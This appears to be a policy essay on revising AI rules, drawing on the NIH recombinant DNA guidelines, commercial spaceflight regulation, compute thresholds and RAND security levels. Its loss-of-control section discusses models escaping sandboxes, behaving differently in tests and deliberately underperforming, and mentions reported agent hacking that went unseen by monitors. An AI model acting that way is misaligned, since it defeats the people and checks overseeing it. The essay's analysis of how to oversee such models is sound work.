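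In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with graded precautions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments into four risk levels, matched each to a degree of containment, and deferred a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes. The scientists expected some of their guesses to be wrong. They wanted the strictest protection at the beginning, called their risk levels "interim assignments" that would be raised or lowered with experience, and suggested annual workshops to reassess them.

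The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also set levels of biological containment, which meant using bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists with NIH funding had to comply. Other federal agencies adopted the same guidelines, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

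Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, thought the recombinant DNA guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he regrets that the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted experts on infection. Those experts knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* in most laboratories, could cause an epidemic. In June 1977, participants at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. But the revised guidelines took effect only in January 1979, a year and a half later.

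The NIH had promised frequent revisions but set no procedure for making them, so opponents of the research could challenge both each change and how the NIH made it. The revision went through two public hearings and a long review by the NIH's parent department. Meanwhile, the NIH had to finish an environmental impact statement and defend two lawsuits, one of which tried to block an experiment designed to measure the risk. Fredrickson writes in the preface to his later memoir that the Asilomar restrictions had also "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out how large the risks were. Joshua Gans's model predicts this problem when evidence comes from use that a rule prevents.

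The most important change in the new guidelines was a procedure for changing them again. Anyone could propose a revision. The NIH published it at least 30 days before a meeting of its advisory committee, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and an official then made the decision. Revisions followed about every three months. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, lists the main ones:

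| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies; many researchers now had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other host cells, and simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler guidelines, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

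In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with a colleague that the guidelines become voluntary. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory but made them much lighter.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. Both men helped to run the system and had reason to judge it favorably, but the dates in Johnson's briefing fit their account.

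The guidelines were also easier to change because they never became a statute. Congress considered at least a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, and none reached a vote of either chamber. If Congress had written the containment levels into law, relaxing them might have taken another act. But nobody could force a private company to follow the guidelines. The NIH could rely on guidelines because it could cut off a scientist's grants, but no government has that kind of power over the leading AI companies.

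The case shows only that a government can relax an early rule. The evidence was reassuring, and the scientists bound by the rules were eager to present it. If experiments had revealed a new danger, the committee would have had to tighten the rules against those scientists' wishes, and nobody knows whether it would have moved as fast.

### The spaceflight learning period

Congress made the opposite decision for commercial spaceflight. In 2004, the year of the first privately funded crewed spaceflight, it barred the aviation regulator, the FAA, from proposing most rules to protect people on board commercial spacecraft. This "learning period" was to last eight years. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) explains that the period gave companies time to develop without burdensome rules. The FAA could still protect people on the ground and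 set requirements for crews. Companies had to tell passengers in writing about the risks, and that the government had not certified the spacecraft. The FAA could write further rules for people on board only in response to a serious injury, a death or a dangerous near miss.

Congress has since extended the learning period at least seven times:

| Law | New end date |
| --- | --- |
| Space launch law, 2004 | October 2012 |
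| Aviation law, 2012 | October 2015 |
| Space launch law, 2015 | October 2023 |
| At least four short extensions, 2023–24 | January 2025, in steps |
| Defence law, December 2024 | January 2028 |

The 2015 law included steps to prepare for the end of the learning period. It required regular reports on the industry's voluntary standards, a set of measures to show when the industry and the FAA were ready for regulation, a transition plan and an independent review. In 2017 the FAA published its indicators of readiness, such as the number of companies offering flights and how much safety data they shared. It did not say how many companies or how much sharing would be enough.

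RAND's independent review, *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023), found that many of the indicators were too vague to measure and that companies treated much of the relevant data as proprietary. Interviewees struggled to name a clear threshold for readiness. The review nevertheless advised Congress to let the learning period expire and give the FAA more resources. The FAA also declared itself and the industry ready for regulation in September 2023. The spaceflight companies on its advisory committee unanimously disagreed, and the committee thought readiness could take decades. Congress extended the learning period again and asked for no new reports.

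The companies want regulation to wait until the industry has developed voluntary standards. But the FAA suspects that the lack of regulation is one reason there are so few standards, and RAND found no sign that the learning period had helped produce them. If the FAA is right, the industry may never meet its own condition for regulation while the learning period lasts.

Supporters of the delay can point to the safety record. *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, no passenger or government astronaut had died on an American commercial spaceflight. A pilot died on a test flight in 2014, which would have allowed the FAA to write new rules, but it wrote none and the accident investigators did not recommend any. But the record is short. Only 51 licensed or permitted missions had carried people by May 2025, and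 one of the 36 suborbital flights among them ended in the fatal accident. Passengers also choose this risk, whereas most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm would have had no say.

### Who has to act

In both cases the people being regulated got the lighter rules they wanted. Biologists had the evidence and a motive to present it, and after 1978 they could take it to a committee that met regularly and made recommendations. Spaceflight companies also had most of the evidence, but they benefited if nothing changed. The FAA could only report to Congress, which could extend the learning period with a few lines in a larger bill.

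AI developers are rich and well organised, so an early AI rule may be more likely to erode than to become permanent, and promised regulation may be easy to postpone. Two cases cannot establish this, and some early rules do last. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that new drugs work, though this rule may have lasted because most people came to think it worthwhile. Still, of the early decisions considered here, the decision not to regulate has proved hardest to reverse.

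### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in May 2024. It required companies that built or used "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and assess the systems' effects every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in 2025 and instead postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

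Then Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined the case, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. ComplianceHub reports that legislators voted 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House to replace the law. Polis signed the new version on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old one would have taken effect.

The replacement drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. Companies must still disclose their use of AI in important decisions and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The state must now write detailed rules, whereas before it could choose whether to write them, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

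The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. According to LawFuel, the court's order also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a longer block. xAI can make that request until 28 days after the state finishes its detailed rules.

Colorado's first law was therefore not permanent, but legislators changed it before it took effect, so they never saw how it worked. The NIH relaxed its guidelines after experts had examined what the bacteria could do, while Colorado acted on predictions of cost and under pressure from a lawsuit. Dropping the duty of care may have spared companies a useless burden or removed a useful protection, but nobody collected the evidence needed to know which. EU legislators likewise postponed their high-risk duties days before most would have begun. For rules like these, the greater danger at present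 seems to be that legislators will weaken them before anyone can learn from them.

### How compute thresholds age

A rule can also go out of date even if its text doesn't change. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that compute thresholds let a regulator identify the most capable models by tracking a few companies with enormous computers. But the thresholds become outdated as developers find ways to get the same capability from less training.

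Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to reproduce it later, as a share of that threshold.

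| Time since the capability appeared | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 19% | 35% | 55% |
| 2 years | 4% | 13% | 30% |
| 3 years | 0.7% | 4% | 17% |

At the middle rate, the training compute needed for the capability falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 27 months. The estimate is based on models released up to 2023, and AI now speeds up AI research, so the rate in the left-hand column may be closer to the present one.

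The compute a model uses while answering widens the gap. If longer reasoning improves a model as much as tripling its training compute would, a developer could reproduce the capability after two years with about 4% of the original training compute instead of 13%. The tripling is an illustration, since the gain varies a lot between tasks. Caputo points out that the EU AI Act counts training compute, so courts would have to stretch its wording to include the compute a model uses when it runs.

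A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as computing gets cheaper, because more developers can afford 10^26 operations and the law will cover models that are no longer near the frontier. A government that wants to regulate only the most capable models should raise the threshold over time, while one that wants to cover models that pose a particular danger should lower it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not correct one that was too high.

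### Tools for correction

A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The spaceflight learning period has one, and it failed because Congress could renew it without deciding whether the industry was ready. Congress could have renewed the three-year preemption in the June 2026 House draft in the same way. A sunset clause on a safety rule carries the opposite risk, that the rule lapses because a divided legislature cannot agree to renew it.

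Scheduled reviews force officials to look at the evidence, but legislators can ignore the findings. The spaceflight reviews had this weakness, and the FAA had designed its indicators to give Congress "maximum flexibility" rather than a pass mark. A review has more effect if the law specifies beforehand what to measure and what will happen if the result is above or below a given value.

Delegated power is faster because officials can change a rule without a new law. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold this way, and the NIH committee's procedure worked similarly. Legislators often add a delay so that they have time to object. For example, the US Transportation Secretary may change the legal definition of a "suborbital rocket", but the change takes effect only 180 days after notice to Congress, according to PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs*. That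 delay is reasonable for rockets, but a frontier model could be replaced before it ends. Officials may also not use the power if they lack staff or fear a fight with the industry.

A grace period can be a year without fines, as in South Korea, or an overlap between old and new rules. When the FAA introduced new licensing rules for space launches, it kept the old ones in force for five years, until March 2026, so that companies could switch when they were ready. Five years would cover many generations of frontier models.

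Executive orders are the easiest rules to undo. President Biden's order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the Commerce Department could define a better one, and President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office. Because one person can cancel such a rule, it will not become permanent, but developers also have little reason to invest in complying with it.

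All of these tools depend on what happens if nobody acts, and a law could set a more sensible default. For example, it could halve a compute threshold every eight months unless an agency published its reasons for choosing another figure. The rule would then continue to cover roughly the models it was meant to cover even if nobody acted, and anyone who wanted a different threshold would have to present evidence. But a falling threshold would eventually cover universities and small companies with harmless models, so the law would also need a minimum level of spending before it applied.

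## Can safety goals be written as testable standards, and who should write them?

A compute threshold is easy to apply because anyone can count operations, but most safety goals are harder to measure. Other industries have turned many such goals into standards. For example, American law turns part of the goal of safe drinking water into a standard by allowing no more than 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre. The standard has four parts:

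- a measurable requirement, which is the concentration of arsenic
- a valid test, meaning one whose result reflects what people care about
- a pass mark, which is 10 micrograms
- someone to check, in this case mostly state officials

The Environmental Protection Agency's health goal for arsenic in drinking water is zero, but the agency set the legal limit at 10 parts per billion, partly because removing more would have cost too much. AI regulators will have to make similar compromises, and for most dangers they don't yet have a valid test.

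### RAND's five security levels

Protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft is the area of frontier AI closest to having a mature standard. RAND (2024) defined five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
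| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

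To build the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A defence against a method generally belongs in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight of the methods matter only from SL4 upwards, so a company that thinks mainly about criminals may never have considered them.

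Some of the measures are easy to check. Suppose hardware lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the place where a company stores a 2-terabyte model. Copying the whole model out would take 200 days, and an inspector could test the limit directly. But RAND's experts disagreed even about this kind of measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and severely disrupt legitimate work.

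Nearly all the experts accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed more about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An inspector can confirm that a company has taken every measure on a list, but can't easily show that those measures would stop a state. States keep most of their attacks secret, and no hired team can imitate an operation that draws on decades of preparation. The levels also have no numerical pass mark, since a system only has to be "likely" to stop its attackers. RAND says that its lists are not a complete standard.

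Security requirements could become a testable standard. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) places them about midway between broad principles and specific rules, and suggests that regulators use the national security community's expertise to write them. A law could specify the kind of attacker a company must resist and let the company replace a listed measure if it convinces an evaluator that its alternative works equally well.

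Companies already use RAND's levels in their safety policies. Google DeepMind recommends protection from about SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. The newsletter ailabwatch, which follows the companies' safety plans, complains that these recommendations come without details or accountability. Anthropic's 2026 policy refers to SL4 in its industry-wide recommendations, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

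Actual security is weaker. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about the method and a good argument for giving evaluators access. But Anthropic said in its August risk report that its safeguards could not handle sophisticated insiders or state attackers with newly discovered software flaws, and that no frontier developer could yet handle them.

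The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into a standard is still a draft. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and add new requirements to an existing federal catalogue of security controls. Among other things, a company would have to disconnect its research network from the internet and isolate the model weights further within that network. The draft leaves basic questions open, such as whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

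The draft begins with whatever takes longest, such as buildings and chips, because a company can't add these quickly once it needs them. That delay makes an unusually clear case for writing a standard early. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, by default, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Anthropic seems to have fulfilled that prediction in November, when it told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

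Research ideas are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five similar levels for them, but limits on data transfer can't stop an idea from leaking through a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

### A standard for loss of control

A developer should also keep control of its models, but this goal is much harder to turn into a standard. At least three kinds of requirement are possible:

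| Requirement | Test | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model rarely acts against instructions | Count violations in many realistic runs | The model may behave differently in tests |
| The safeguards hold even if the model tries to escape | Tell the model to escape and count its successes | Each new model is a different attacker |
| The company stops quickly when something goes wrong | Plant an alarm and time the response | Nobody responds if no alarm goes off |

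The first is closest to the goal. Showing with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a violation. Developers can do that many, but they also have to decide which runs to count. Anthropic's searches for break-ins found a rate of one in 47,000 among transcripts of hacking tests but one in 120 million among transcripts of many kinds, although both found mostly the same incidents. A company could therefore pass or fail depending on which transcripts the standard included. And if the model can recognise a test, even a perfect score may not predict how it behaves outside tests.

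The second requirement avoids some of this by treating the model as an attacker, much as RAND treats a hacker. The UK's AI Security Institute already does this in its sandbox tests. Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned model as an insider threat and expect many defences against spies to work against it too. They left measures specific to such models for a later draft. The result of an escape test doesn't depend on the model's intentions unless the model deliberately underperforms. However, a sandbox that holds this year's model may not hold next year's, so the company would have to repeat the test for every significant improvement. Someone would also have to choose a pass mark when a single escape might cause a disaster.

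The third requirement tests the company instead of the model. For example, an evaluator could plant realistic alerts at OpenAI without warning and measure how often staff dismissed a severe alert or paused the activity within the company's own 30-minute limit. A legislature could write this requirement today, with a pass mark. But this alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitor on those tests, so the law would also have to specify where monitors must run.

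I would use the third requirement now and the second to compare safeguards, but I wouldn't yet let a release depend on the first. Even this would go further than official practice. In its criticism of OpenAI's June plan for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement, hacking or biological weapons. It also warned that definitions can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

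### Safety cases and the risk of paperwork

If no test is good enough, a standard can require a process, such as keeping records or having a named person approve each release. It can also require a safety case, which is an argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each step. For a model used only inside a company, the main claim might be that the model can't escape and cause a catastrophe. The developer could argue that the model lacks the ability, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. An evaluator would then look for the weakest step in the argument.

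Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases suit a new technology because the developer has to state its assumptions, and different developers can use different evidence. A safety case can combine several imperfect tests, but it can't make them valid. Critics of using safety cases to pace AI development argue that nobody can yet make a convincing one for a dangerously capable model. If they are right, a strict evaluator would reject every case, and a lenient one might accept a case because it is well written.

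A safety case can miss a fatal hazard. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its operators and contractors had completed a safety case shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They left many hazards unresolved and missed the fire risk that probably destroyed the aircraft.

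AI developers face a similar temptation, since each release without a disaster makes the next safety case easier to believe. One remedy is to require predictions in safety cases. A developer might have to state how many severe alerts it expects over the next three months, and which kinds would show that its argument was wrong. The evaluator could then compare the predictions with what happened, because accurate predictions are harder to fake than a persuasive document.

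### What NIST and other bodies have finished

In the United States, most official work on AI standards takes place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models and writes guidance, but it can't impose rules on companies.

NIST's finished guidance is mainly about process. It published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, also finished in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A company can follow all three without showing that any particular model is safe.

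Work on specific dangers and tests has moved more slowly. NIST published drafts of guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and January 2025, and CAISI published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026. There is a similar gap in the EU, where the first harmonised standard to be ready covered quality management. Industry groups are also working on methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers work out which attackers might use a model and what damage they could do.

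*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August the White House had no plans to publish the framework for its voluntary reviews of new frontier models. The details of a weapons test may need to stay secret, but if the criteria are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or whether officials treated two companies alike. The reviews also reportedly exempt American open-weight models, even though developers can't recall them after release.

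### Who should write and check the standards

Government agencies are the most obvious choice to write the standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. It bases this approach on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test them against real incidents. These agencies know far more about weapons than any auditor, and they have access to secret information. But they would have six months to publish the levels. That may be feasible for theft, where they could start from RAND's work, but for loss of control they would probably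 produce a list of processes.

A second option is a regulatory market, which Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators, and each AI company must hire one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the outcome, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would work similarly. A private market for audits is already forming without licences. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions an audit framework that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies.

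Private regulators can pay enough to attract experts and can change their methods quickly. But a regulatory market needs a measurable outcome even more than an agency does, because if officials can't measure the remaining risk, they can't distinguish an efficient private regulator from a lenient one, and companies will prefer the lenient one. Assigning regulators at random would stop companies from choosing, but it would also remove much of the competition between regulators.

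The third option is an industry body under government supervision. The Treasury Department wants a version of FINRA, the private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them from the business. FINRA is funded by the industry and overseen by the SEC, the federal securities regulator. An AI version would have access to the industry's expertise, but because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of brokerage firms, a few companies could dominate the body or use its rules against a new competitor.

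Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, rejects all designs that ultimately put a federal official in charge. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) starts from a Supreme Court decision in June that left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answering to the White House. A president could therefore dismiss the head of an AI agency at will, and the Treasury's proposed body would report to an official who could be dismissed in the same way.

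Gadinis thinks companies have already built much of what a regulator would demand. They publish safety frameworks and describe each model's limits, and some let outsiders test models before release. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019. But companies can't supply an independent check, so Gadinis wants a written standard and auditors who verify that each company follows it.

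Accounting offers a precedent for who should write the standards. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for 25 years the committee effectively answered only to the profession. The US Securities and Exchange Commission then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it reformed. In 2001 the committee's successor became independent of the industry that funded it, with full-time members who gave up their other affiliations. Since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto who sits on the board, but not what it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

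This is a good model for keeping companies and politicians away from the text of a standard. But it took 28 years, and the decisive pressure came from a government regulator. An AI board would probably need similar pressure from the same government that Gadinis doesn't trust to run an agency. Independence also wouldn't give the board a valid test. Accountants had measured profits and debts for centuries before 1973, so their main task was to agree on methods. An AI board could soon write standards for records, incident reports and internal controls, but it would then face the same gaps as NIST.

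Accounting also shows that auditors need supervision. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, which earned large fees from it, approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a separate board to inspect auditors. An AI standards board would need a similar body to inspect AI auditors from the start, since developers would otherwise choose and pay their own auditors.

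These options can be combined. National security agencies could write the standards for weapons and theft, an independent board could write those for company processes, and licensed auditors could check compliance with both. A government would still have to enforce the results.

### The White House accord

For now, the United States has chosen voluntary self-regulation at the federal level. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

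1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and the company ensures that the model doesn't hack other systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

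The layers address the risk that executives will ignore internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Executives are more likely to act on warnings that also reach an outside auditor and a board committee they don't control.

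But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that self-regulation isn't enough to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This weakens the third layer in particular. If a company decides to monitor only its released products, an auditor can truthfully report that the controls work, even though nobody is watching the agents in its research cluster.

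Supporters can reply that the accord is quick, and that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. It also leaves room to turn the measures into law later. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. A short law could provide much of this by requiring all four layers and having someone other than the company decide what the auditor must examine.

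### Embedded evaluators

Most outside evaluators visit for a few weeks or read reports the company has prepared, while embedded evaluators have what Amodei calls "employee-like access". In September, Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for its competitors, and it has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Other dangerous industries commonly have outside overseers on site. The Pentagon stations its own staff in contractors' factories, and the government places examiners in large banks and nuclear plants. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies in the same way. On-site examiners are especially useful for assessing loss of control because so much of the evidence is informal. An evaluator who talked both to the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May and to the leaders who handled the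 July outage might have connected the two, while a visitor with a checklist probably wouldn't have known to ask.

An embedded evaluator can also judge whether a company follows its procedures when it is in a hurry, which partly makes up for the lack of valid tests. But this relies on one person's judgement instead of a pass mark, so two evaluators may judge the same company differently. Evaluators are closer to consultants than inspectors if the company can end their access or veto what they publish. They also need the right to report a danger to someone outside the company.

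People who share an office for years also tend to become sympathetic to each other, so the US nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. Seven years is far too long in frontier AI. An evaluator there might need to move after one or two, and there are few companies to move to.
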